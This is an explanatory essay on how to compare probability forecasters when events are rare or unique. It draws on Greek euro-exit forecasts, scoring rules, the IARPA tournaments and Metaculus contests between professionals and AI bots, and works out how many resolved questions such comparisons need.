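# Telling forecasting methods apart when the events are rare and unique

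## Rare events, one-off events and scored forecasts

A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow or a 5 percent chance of war this year. A forecasting method is any repeatable procedure for producing these numbers. A weather service runs a computer model, for example, while in a prediction market traders buy and sell bets and the price serves as the probability. The usual way to compare two methods is to wait for the outcomes, score each forecast against what happened, and average the scores. This works well for rain because there is a new outcome to score every day. It works badly for wars, coups, state collapses or disasters caused by AI, because years pass without one and each differs from the last.

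The Greek debt crisis of 2015 is a convenient small example. That spring the Greek government was running out of money. The news agency Reuters had polled economists for years on the chance that Greece would leave the euro, which no member had ever done. *Less than one-in-three chance of Greece leaving euro zone this year* (Dey, 2015) reported a Reuters poll of nearly 70 economists on 28 May. Their probabilities for an exit that year ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with a median of 30. A month later Greece shut its banks and the probabilities rose. The rating agency S&P put the chance at 50 percent, according to Huddleston (2015), in *S&P says there's a 50% chance Greece will leave the euro*, and traders on the prediction market Hypermind put it at nearly 50, according to The Market Monetarist's *Hypermind prediction* (2015). The forecasts in Bloomberg's *El-Erian sees 85% chance of Greek exit*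 (2015) ranged from 20 percent at the bank BNP Paribas to 85 percent from Mohamed El-Erian, the former head of the bond investor Pimco. On 5 July Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms. Nick Kounis, an economist at ABN Amro, raised his estimate from 30 to 60 percent in about a week, according to Fox Business' *Banks Move 'Grexit' to Base Case Scenario*. Greece then reached a deal with its creditors and kept the euro. After the deal, the median in the Reuters poll, which had reached 55 percent, fell back to 30, according to Fin24's *New debt deal has not knocked Grexit off the table* (2015).

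We can't easily tell which of these forecasts was better, partly because some answer different questions. El-Erian's was about the next few weeks, while Morgan Stanley's 60 percent was about the period to the end of 2016. The answers in the May poll are easier to compare, since everyone answered one question at about the same time. One economist answered 5 percent and another 60. Greece stayed in the euro, so the first was closer to the outcome. But the deal came out of an all-night summit that could have ended otherwise. The economist at 5 percent may have been complacent and lucky, and nobody can run 2015 again to find out.

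### Rare events and one-off events

Rarity and uniqueness both make forecasts hard to judge, and people often confuse the two. A rare event belongs to a type that seldom happens, whether or not its instances resemble one another. A one-off event has no close precedents, so it is unclear which past cases to compare it with.

Large earthquakes are rare but not one-off events. The United States Geological Survey's best guess, in *Another Large Quake in the next 100 years?*, is that earthquakes like the one that struck San Francisco in 1906 happen about every 200 years, with about a 2 percent chance of one in the next 30. Testing that forecast alone means waiting 30 years for a single outcome, which will probably be that no such earthquake happened. However, geologists broadly know what would count as another case, and they can look for more cases in other places. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts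 Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how seismologists divide a region into small cells, forecast the earthquakes in each cell over five years, and score every cell. Most cells have no earthquakes, so the evidence builds up slowly.

An election under new rules has the opposite problem. New Zealand held its first general election under proportional representation in 1996. Nobody thought the governing National Party was very unlikely to stay in office (it did, in a coalition), so the event was not rare. But it was unclear whether a forecaster should consult New Zealand's own earlier elections, all held under the old rules, or first elections after a reform in other countries, with other parties. More data would not have settled which record was relevant.

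Some events are both rare and one-off. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the example of a cyberattack that leaves the United States completely defenseless. It has never happened, most people would call it improbable, and there is no obvious list of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The Greek exit was a one-off, but many forecasters put its probability between 30 and 50 percent, so they hardly saw it as rare. The difference between one-off and ordinary events is also a matter of degree. Mellers and colleagues note the view that every event is unique in some way, and that everything depends on how one chooses the comparison.

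Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency supplies the probability. *Interpretations of Probability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem with its author's chance of living to 80. He belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers, and the class of philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs between them. Greece in 2015 belonged to the class of euro members, none of which had left since the currency began in 1999. It also belonged to the class of countries in strained currency unions, and the Czech and Slovak union of 1993 had lasted only weeks. A forecaster who starts from the euro's record would put the initial probability of Greece leaving near zero, while one who starts from strained currency unions would put it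 much higher.

The problem arises even when records are plentiful. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate across all his other exams, or from the failure rate of all the other students in statistics. Both estimates are sensible, but they will usually differ because they use different information. The best estimate would combine Karl's record with the difficulty of the exam, but Dawid finds it "far from obvious" how to do that.

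### What "20 percent" means for a single event

On one reading, a probability is a frequency, so 20 percent means that the event happens in 20 of every 100 comparable cases. This reading works poorly for single events. A coin tossed only once comes up heads either 0 or 100 percent of the time, however biased it is. Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on frequencies, accepted this consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person. By that standard, the probabilities given by all 70 economists in the Reuters poll were meaningless.

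The other common reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied to betting. Your probability for a Greek exit is 20 percent if 20 euros is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 100 euros if Greece leaves. This gives a one-off forecast a clear meaning, but the forecaster still has to choose which cases to compare the event with. The philosopher Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that probability as degree of belief has its own variant of this problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief must still choose among objective considerations. The betting definition also doesn't settle whose price is right, since two people can hold consistent beliefs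 at 5 and at 60 percent.

They cannot learn this from one outcome either. BNP Paribas put the chance of Greece leaving at 20 percent, which was compatible with Greece leaving or staying, and Greece stayed. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, but it is weak evidence when comparing forecasts. The economist at 5 percent had given a 95 percent chance to what happened, and the economist at 60 percent had given it 40 percent, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally credible beforehand should now favor the first by about 70 to 30, which is far from certainty.

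President Obama's advisers faced the same problem in 2011, when they estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, reports that their answers ranged from about 35 to 95 percent, with a median of about 75. Obama, according to Tetlock, said it sounded like a coin flip, and later described it in an interview as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, and Dawid, who uses the episode as an example, asks whether that result justified the 55 percent "in any sense". It is hard to see how it could justify that one number.

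When an event has no class of similar events, the forecaster's own forecasts can serve as the class. An evaluator can collect every forecast of 20 percent, whatever the subject, and count how often the events happened. Forecasts about a Greek exit, a Russian election and a naval clash can all be counted together. If about a fifth of the events happened, and the frequencies also match the forecasts at 40 and 70 percent, the forecaster is calibrated. But calibration alone doesn't separate a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day from one who can predict which days it will rain. Telling them apart requires a score that also rewards forecasts such as 90 percent when it is going to rain and 5 percent when it is not.

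### Scoring rules

A forecast can be scored only if it includes a number. Tetlock observes that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about 10 percent to about 85 percent, which suits pundits who don't want to be proved wrong. Such vague wording can also have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30 percent chance of success and wrote that it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, President Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that success was more likely than that.

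The plain gap between forecast and outcome is a bad score for a probability because it can reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an exit is 30 percent. If the penalty is the gap, reporting 30 percent gives an average penalty of 0.42 (a gap of 0.7 three times in ten and of 0.3 otherwise), while reporting zero gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by reporting a probability he or she does not believe. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability he or she believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Seismologists had ranked earthquake models with a score modelled on pooled betting, but Serafini and colleagues proved that it is improper in general, so on average it can favor a wrong model over the one that generated the data.

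Two strictly proper rules dominate the field. Write q for the forecast probability that the event happens. Lower scores are better under both.

- Brier score: (1 − q)² if the event happens, q² if it does not.
- Log score: −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

The case for the Brier score takes two lines of algebra, which Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets out. If the event really has probability p, the expected score is

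p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast, and the term (q − p)² is the forecaster's error, which reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. Aldous leaves open what a "true" p is. The algebra also holds if p is the probability the forecaster believes, so forecasters still expect their best score when they report what they believe.

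The median forecast in the May 2015 poll of economists was a 30 percent chance that Greece would leave the euro zone. Greece stayed, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 and a log score of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If Greece had left, the scores would have been 0.7² = 0.49 and −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The same calculations for the lowest and highest forecasts in the poll are below.

| Forecast of an exit | Brier, Greece stays | Brier, Greece leaves | Log, Greece stays | Log, Greece leaves |
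|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The log score grows without limit as a forecaster assigns a lower and lower probability to something that then happens, while the Brier score can never exceed 1. Published Brier scores are often twice as large because tournaments add the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no". Mellers and colleagues write out this doubled sum for a forecaster who gave Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 40 percent chance of being ousted, but they print the single-gap score of 0.16 instead of the doubled score of 0.32.

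If the chance of an exit in May really was 30 percent, the economist at 5 percent was off by 25 points and the one at 60 percent by 30. The first was therefore the slightly better forecaster, with an expected Brier score of 0.2725 against 0.3000, an advantage of 0.0275. But the observed gap would be 0.3575 in favor of the first economist if Greece stayed, or 0.7425 in favor of the second if it left. The expected advantage is less than a tenth of the smaller gap. Detecting it requires averaging scores over many questions, and the number needed depends on how far apart the forecasters are.

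### The IARPA tournaments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, made the largest attempt to collect enough questions. Between 2011 and 2015 it paid five university teams to compete in four year-long geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each team recruited its own forecasters and devised its own ways to elicit and combine their opinions (Mellers 2014), and IARPA scored every team on the same metric. The questions had definite wording and deadlines. One, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, the team that Mellers and Tetlock led, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on about 500 questions.

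The Good Judgment Project won IARPA's forecasting tournament every year. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that its average Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of IARPA's control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Mellers and colleagues attribute its success to finding talented forecasters, giving an interactive course in probabilistic reasoning, having people work in teams, and putting the top 2 percent of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. They also credit a formula for merging forecasts. It averaged them on the log-odds scale, with more weight on recent forecasts and on people with good records, and then usually pushed the result toward 0 or 1, on the theory that a crowd jointly has more information than its average reflects. Squaring the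 odds, for instance, turns a crowd average of 70 percent into about 84 percent.

Comparing forecasting methods, such as markets, poll medians, training courses and merging formulas, differs from comparing people. A person's record is evidence about that person, and it mixes skill with luck in proportions that are hard to separate. A method can be run again with other people, so an experimenter can vary the method while keeping the groups alike on average. The Good Judgment Project did this within its own team by randomly assigning volunteers to train or not, and to work alone or in groups. Teams beat people working alone four years in a row, and because assignment was random, teamwork is the likely cause. The project's win over rival universities is harder to interpret because the university teams differed in volunteers, software and formulas all at once. The final margin shows that the whole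 package was better, but not which part made the difference. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents the contests as a level field for individuals, teams and algorithms alike. That is fair as a description of the scoring, but a win means something different for each. Superforecasters are harder to classify, because each is a person, but anyone could repeat the procedure of picking last year's top 2 percent and putting them together.

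The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. IARPA wanted questions that would show differences in skill and resolve soon enough to give feedback. Tetlock and colleagues explain that this ruled out questions so hard that skill would help virtually nobody, such as whether the S&P 500 share index will rise tomorrow, and questions so easy that virtually everybody would get them right, such as whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. Expert question writers therefore kept to events they judged in advance to be 10 to 90 percent likely.

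The tournaments therefore contain plenty of one-off events but almost no rare ones, because IARPA deliberately excluded them. Pooling unlike questions makes up for the missing reference class, but not for the missing rare events. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody had tested whether their ways of choosing and training forecasters help with events in the tails, a point at the center of their dispute with the risk theorist Nassim Taleb. The tournaments included questions about the Greek crisis, such as one on the gap between German and Spanish borrowing costs, but would have excluded an earthquake with a 2 percent chance of happening.

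## How many resolved questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

The Good Judgment Project collected about 500 questions in four years, far more than most forecasting contests. Whether 500 is enough to tell two forecasters apart depends on how much they differ. For ordinary events, a short calculation gives the number of questions needed, but probabilities below 10 percent raise additional problems.

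### The sample size for a paired comparison

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions. One always states the true probability p, and the other states q. On each question, subtract the first forecaster's Brier score from the second's. The result is the first forecaster's gain. It equals (1 − q)² − (1 − p)² if the event happens and q² − p² if it does not. By the earlier algebra for the expected Brier score, the average gain is

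(p − q)²

which is the second forecaster's squared error. The gain on a single question jumps between two values that lie 2|p − q| apart, so its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is

2|p − q| × √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose p is 50 percent and q is 60 percent. The better forecaster scores 0.25 every time, while the other scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. So the better forecaster loses by 0.09 half the time and wins by 0.11 the other half. The average gain is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the effect of luck on a single question is ten times as large as the difference in skill.

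Averaging over n questions leaves the expected gain unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n. Statisticians call the result the standard error. A one-sided 5 percent test declares the first forecaster better only if the average gain exceeds 1.64 standard errors, because luck would produce so large a gain in only 5 percent of contests between equals. Researchers usually also want 80 percent statistical power, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times in five. For that, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the bar, or 2.49 in total. Setting (p − q)² equal to 2.49 standard errors and solving for n gives

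n ≈ 6.2 × 4p(1 − p) / (p − q)².

| True probability | Mistaken forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 60% | about 620 |
| 50% | 70% | about 155 |
| 30% | 35% | about 2,100 |
| 30% | 40% | about 520 |
| 30% | 50% | about 130 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed. If one forecaster correctly says 50 percent and the other says 60, a test on 100 questions detects the difference about a quarter of the time. The worse forecaster finishes ahead whenever 56 or more of the 100 events happen, which is about 14 percent of the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) used the same reasoning in *Foresight Arena* to plan a contest in which AI agents try to beat the prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Assuming even odds and forecasts that typically differ from the price by 15 points, they found that it takes about 350 questions to detect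 an edge of 0.02 in Brier score and about 1,400 to detect an edge of 0.01.

Real forecasters are never perfect, so both will usually be wrong to some degree. If they state a and b, the average gain is (b − p)² − (a − p)², which factors into (b − a)(a + b − 2p). The standard deviation is proportional to |b − a|, so that term cancels, and the required number becomes

n ≈ 6.2 × 4p(1 − p) / (a + b − 2p)².

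Two forecasters can disagree widely and still take many questions to tell apart. Two economists put the chance of a Greek exit at 5 and 60 percent. If the true probability was 30 percent, one was 25 points too low and the other 30 points too high, so a + b − 2p is only 5 points. Separating them would take about 2,100 such questions, as many as separating a perfect forecaster from one who is 5 points off. Separating economists at 40 and 50 percent would take fewer than 60, because both would be too high, one by 10 points and the other by 20.

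### Why both must answer the same questions

The formula relies on a paired comparison. Some questions are hard for everyone, and comparing two separate averages adds that shared difficulty to the noise. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025), on an AI forecasting system, takes the difference in Brier score on each question, shifts the differences so that they average zero, and redraws them at random 10,000 times to see how often luck alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. It warns that the same gap is hard to detect using separate confidence intervals for the two scores.

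*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compares several language models on 1,499 questions, and its results show this effect. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149, with a 95 percent interval from 0.141 to 0.157. The smaller GPT-5 Mini had 0.155, with an interval from 0.146 to 0.163. When the researchers redrew the questions 10,000 times, GPT-5 ranked ahead of GPT-5 Mini in 99.1 percent of the draws, even though the two intervals share about two-thirds of their width and might on their own suggest a tie.

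Some prominent comparisons can't use pairing because the forecasters answered different questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has scored both superforecasters and language models. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute as confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but its objection is sound. Without shared questions, an analyst has to estimate how hard each set was, and an error in that estimate looks just like a difference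 in skill. Also, "statistically indistinguishable" means only that a test found no difference, and how informative that is depends on whether the test could have detected one.

### A simulation with perfect forecasters

A simulation leads to the same conclusion without assuming a fixed gap between forecasters. Nikos Bosse describes it in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, which he wrote while at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts. Each of the 1,000 runs drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and an outcome for each. One forecaster always reported the true probability, and four others reported it with different amounts of random noise added.

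Bosse added the noise to the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a change of the same number of percentage points is a larger update near 0 or 100 percent. Moving from 50 to 55 percent changes the odds from 10:10 to 11:9, while moving from 94.5 to 99.5 percent changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. Bosse then compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one using a paired t-test on the log score. A t-test estimates the standard deviation from the data instead of assuming it.

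The perfect forecaster had an average log score of 0.501 and the noisiest 0.581. With 100 questions, which is a lot for a tournament, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8 percent of contests. A forecaster with half as much noise, who missed the true probability by 6.5 points on average, beat the perfect one in about 24 percent.

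We can use these winning rates to estimate how many questions it takes to tell the forecasters apart. The perfect forecaster lost 24 percent of 50-question contests, which means its average gain was about 0.7 standard errors. Reliable detection requires 2.49 standard errors, or 3.5 times as much. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, that takes about 12 times as many questions, or roughly 600. For the noisiest forecaster, the same calculation gives about 160. Bosse's setup also makes detection look easier than it is in practice, because every question was independent of the others.

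A difference between two forecasters can matter even if 100 questions can't reveal it. One reader of the simulation suggested that such forecasters might be too close for anyone to care, but Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter. Simple arithmetic supports this. An insurer who charges 30 cents per euro of cover against a 40 percent risk loses an average of ten cents per euro insured, whether or not the first 100 contracts reveal the mistake. The reader's point holds for much smaller errors, although how much they matter also depends on the stakes.

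### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run the best-known real contest of this kind since 2024. It pays ten professional forecasters to answer about 100 questions a season that AI forecasting bots also answer, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals are compared with a team of ten leading bots, and on yes-or-no questions each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. To avoid choosing bots that were just lucky, Metaculus selects the bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer. The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, and it is negative when the professionals did better.

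In the second quarter of 2025, the bots clearly lost to the professionals. Metaculus reported an average bot score of −20.03 over 93 shared questions, with a 95 percent interval from −28.63 to −11.41 and a p-value of 0.00001. Metaculus's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* reports that in spring 2026 the bot team averaged −1.25 over 99 shared questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The one-sided p-value was 0.247, so two equal teams would produce a professional lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

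The interval also reveals how noisy the contest was. It extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, which is 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.8 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points on a single question. If the true gap is 1.25 points, confirming it takes

6.2 × (18 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,300 questions.

That is about thirteen contests of the same size. At three a year they would take more than four years, and the gap would change in that time because the bots would keep changing. The 2025 gap was so wide that, by the same calculation, fewer than 30 questions would have been enough to establish it, even though the standard deviation that season was more than twice as large.

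The bots have almost certainly closed most of the gap with the professionals, since the two seasons' intervals are far apart. The seasons used different questions, which weakens the comparison a little, but hardly enough to explain a 19-point change. But it is still unclear who is ahead now. Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, and the bots made up ground by winning some of the others by wide margins.

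The next contest was inconclusive, with an average of −0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The change since spring was not significant either. If the true gap is 0.26 points and the scores vary as much as they did in spring, confirming it would take about 30,000 questions, and a gap that small may not be worth measuring.

### Correlated questions and the effective number

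All of these figures assume that the questions are independent. In 2024 Metaculus asked, separately for each of 15 countries, whether the country would confirm infections with Clade I mpox, a strain of the virus, before the end of the year. If the virus spread, many answers would be yes, and if it stayed contained, nearly all would be no. We learn less about forecasting skill from 15 such questions than from 15 unrelated ones.

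The usual way to express the loss is the effective number of questions, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. If the gains on any two questions have correlation r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is 100/10.9, or about 9. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a million questions provide no more information than ten independent ones. No number of such questions could then provide as much information as the 620 independent ones needed to separate 50 from 60 percent.

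Few question sets are that bad, because questions are usually correlated within topics, not across the whole set. The relevant correlation is between the gains, which depend on the forecasts as well as the outcomes. If one forecaster is too high on every mpox question, a single outbreak decides all 15 comparisons. If the same forecaster is too high on some countries and too low on others, some of the luck cancels out.

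Metaculus gives logically related questions less weight. In a group of N such questions, each counts for log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1) of a question. A group of three has a total weight of 1.5, and 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship have a total weight of about six. For 15 questions the total is 3.75, which is what the formula above gives at a correlation of about 0.2. Metaculus admits that reasonable people could choose other weights and that the method misses part of the correlation. In an early version of the bot contest, weighting moved one of Metaculus's own bots, which had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, from 13th place to sixth. It moved another bot, with more than 100 forecasts, from 18th to 36th.

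The same thing happens outside forecasting. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test for language models that covers 14 subjects. The test had too few questions to separate four of nine pairs of models ranked next to each other when the analysis treated all the questions as independent, and six of the nine when it grouped the questions by subject.

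### Why more forecasters don't help

Recruiting more people does not make up for a shortage of questions. Suppose 1,000 volunteers take one training course and 1,000 take another, and all of them forecast the same 50 events, each with a true probability of 50 percent. Graduates of the better course say 50 percent on average and the others say 60. Large groups remove the luck of who happened to enroll. But everyone faces the same 50 outcomes, and if 30 of the events happen to occur, the scores will favor the group that said 60 percent. The standard error from the outcomes alone is 0.10/√50, or 0.014, which is larger than the better course's expected gain of 0.01 and would be the same with a million volunteers.

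For comparing the Good Judgment Project's methods, the sample was closer to 500 than to the million forecasts it collected, and smaller still to the extent that the questions were related. The project could draw firm conclusions mainly because its margins over its rivals were so large. Large groups still helped the project measure precisely how training or teamwork changed people's answers to those particular questions, but the number of questions limited how well it could tell whether the change would help on others.

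Researchers can easily rerun a language model many times, but the same limit applies. The *AIA Forecaster* report notes that its resampling ignores the variation in a model's answers from one run to the next. Repeated runs would measure that variation, but they would not reduce the uncertainty from chance in how events turned out.

### The likelihood ratio

Standard tests become unreliable when there are very few questions. In a Metaculus example, a bot had five weighted questions, and a t-test gave an interval of −115 to 130 for its average score, while a resampling method gave −4 to 10. The second interval is misleadingly narrow because resampling a handful of similar scores can only produce more similar scores.

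The likelihood ratio works with any number of questions, including one. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. For the two economists on the Greek exit, it was 2.4 to 1. For several independent questions, the ratios multiply, and the logarithm of the product equals the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores.

On the 63 yes-or-no questions of spring 2026, the bots' Metaculus scores averaged −2.51 points, for a total of −158. Dividing the total by 100 gives a log ratio of 1.58 in the professionals' favor, which means their forecasts made that set of answers about five times as probable as the bots' forecasts did. This is mild evidence, and related questions make it weaker still.

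There is a theoretical reason to prefer this measure. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that honest forecasts do best on average, and *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that several proper rules often fail to detect serious errors in samples of realistic size. The paper cites Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result that comparing likelihoods is the best possible way to tell two fully specified distributions apart.

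The ratio can also grow quickly. If the truth is 50 percent and the forecasts are 50 and 60, the log ratio grows by about 0.02 per question, so it takes about 150 questions on average to reach 20 to 1, a quarter of the 620 in the table. The number is lower because the calculation assumes that one of the two forecasters is exactly right. If the truth is 55 percent instead, the two forecasts are equally wrong, and the ratio moves up and down with no trend. It will still reach 20 to 1 in favor of one forecaster or the other after about 220 questions on average. So a large ratio shows which set of forecasts fits the outcomes better, but on its own it is poor evidence that the same forecaster will do better next time.

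### Checking the score as results arrive

Questions resolve one by one, and people look at the leaderboard while they wait. An ordinary significance test has a 5 percent error rate only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Someone who tests after every question and stops at the first significant result will find a winner between equal forecasters far more often than that.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. The test can be described as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each question resolves, bets against the claim that the first forecaster is on average no better than the second. The bets are designed so that, if the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, no matter when he or she quits. By Ville's inequality, the chance that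 the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most one in 20, so reaching 20 dollars is evidence against the claim at the 5 percent level. Choe and Ramdas call the running wealth an e-process. They also use it to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95 percent probability of containing the true average difference between the forecasters at every moment.

The method requires a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, but it works without assuming that the outcomes are independent or that either forecaster is right. Its intervals are somewhat wider than ordinary ones. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, though, the chance that the ordinary intervals had missed the true value at some point rose well above 5 percent and kept increasing.

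Choe and Ramdas applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight with forecasts from the final online betting odds before each game. The betting odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in Brier score, and the gambler's dollar had grown to 2,979 dollars. But the interval settled on the side of the betting odds only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons, and few fields have that much data.

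Evidence from such a test can also weaken over time. The same researchers compared two ways of correcting rain forecasts in Brussels. One appeared better as early as 2012, lost its statistical lead from late 2012 to late 2015, and regained it from 2016. An evaluator who stopped in 2012 would have been right about the early record but missed the three years when the lead disappeared.

Two difficulties remain for forecasts of world events. First, the theory is simplest when each outcome arrives before the next forecast, but questions about politics overlap for months. Choe and Ramdas offer more conservative versions for forecasts made further ahead, but describe finding a more powerful one as a challenging problem. Second, early results can be a biased sample. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that ask whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20 percent chance.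 After one year, about two of the events will have happened, and no question can have resolved "no". A forecaster who said 50 percent on everything will then be ahead of one who correctly said 20 percent, and will stay ahead until the last year. Counting each question only on its scheduled date fixes this, but it means waiting the full ten years.

### Letting machines write the questions

Some researchers address the shortage of questions by taking large numbers of them from prediction markets. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets and compares language models pair by pair on the questions that both answered. The answers are already public, so they may be in a model's training data.

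Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch instead had language models write questions about future events. AI agents with web access turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could later look up the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three passed, and 1,499 were left after duplicates were removed. Several months later, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth settled any disagreements. About 29 percent of the answers were yes.

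A human expert checked 100 of the questions, spending about 13 minutes on each. The researchers estimate from this sample that about 4 percent of the questions were flawed enough to need canceling, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus, and that the machines got about 5 percent of the answers wrong. A 5 percent error rate does limited harm when the base rate is 29 percent.

A set of 1,499 independent questions would be more than enough to separate forecasts of 50 and 60 percent, or to confirm a gap like that between the professionals and the bots in spring 2026. It is harder to say how independent the questions are. The researchers had a language model rate random pairs within each topic, and it judged 70 percent of them completely different. But differently worded questions can still depend on the same events. The set contains 121 questions on Gaza war diplomacy, and if their correlation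 were 0.1, they would carry about as much information as nine independent questions. The researchers also noticed that questions on whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months nearly always resolved "no", so a forecaster who has learned this pattern gains on all of them.

The selection also limits what the set can test. Every question resolved between mid-October and the end of December 2025, so none is about the next decade. The designers wanted questions with base rates away from 0 and 100 percent, on which better research leads to better forecasts. They kept the few with forecasts below 2 percent, and the set includes some dramatic possibilities, such as a NATO member shooting down a crewed Russian military aircraft in its own airspace. But a pipeline that starts from the week's news mostly produces questions about things already under way, such as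 court cases, loan reviews and drug approvals. It will seldom produce one about a coup in a country that isn't in the news, or a kind of disaster that has never happened.

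## What changes when the events are rare

The sample sizes so far were for events with a 30 or 50 percent chance of happening. When an event is rare, percentage points are a poor measure of a forecaster's error. Saying 51 percent when the truth is 50 is a trivial mistake, but a forecaster who says 2 percent when the truth is 1 expects twice as many events as will happen on average. It is therefore more useful to ask how long it takes to tell a forecaster who states the true probability, p, from one who states 2p.

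### The rule of 25 occurrences

In the formula for a paired comparison, the gap between p and 2p is p itself. The number of questions needed becomes

n ≈ 6.2 × 4p(1 − p) / p² ≈ 25(1 − p) / p.

| True probability | Mistaken forecast | Questions needed | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 220 | 22 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,450 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 25,000 | 25 |

The number of questions grows about tenfold from each row to the next, but the last column hardly changes. An evaluator has to see the event happen roughly 25 times, whatever its rate, to tell a correct forecast from one twice as high.

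This is because nearly all the evidence is in the number of times the event happens. If p is right, the event should happen about 25 times in those questions, and if 2p is right, about 50 times. The forecast of p gets the better Brier score if the count is below 37.5, the midpoint, and 2p gets the better score if it is above. A count that averages 25 has a standard deviation of about 5, the square root of 25, so the midpoint is 2.5 standard deviations away, which is the distance the test requires.

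The figure of 25 applies to a forecast that is double the true value. If the forecast is triple the true value, detecting the error takes only about 6 occurrences. If it is half the true value, detecting the error takes about 100, because the forecast is off by fewer percentage points.

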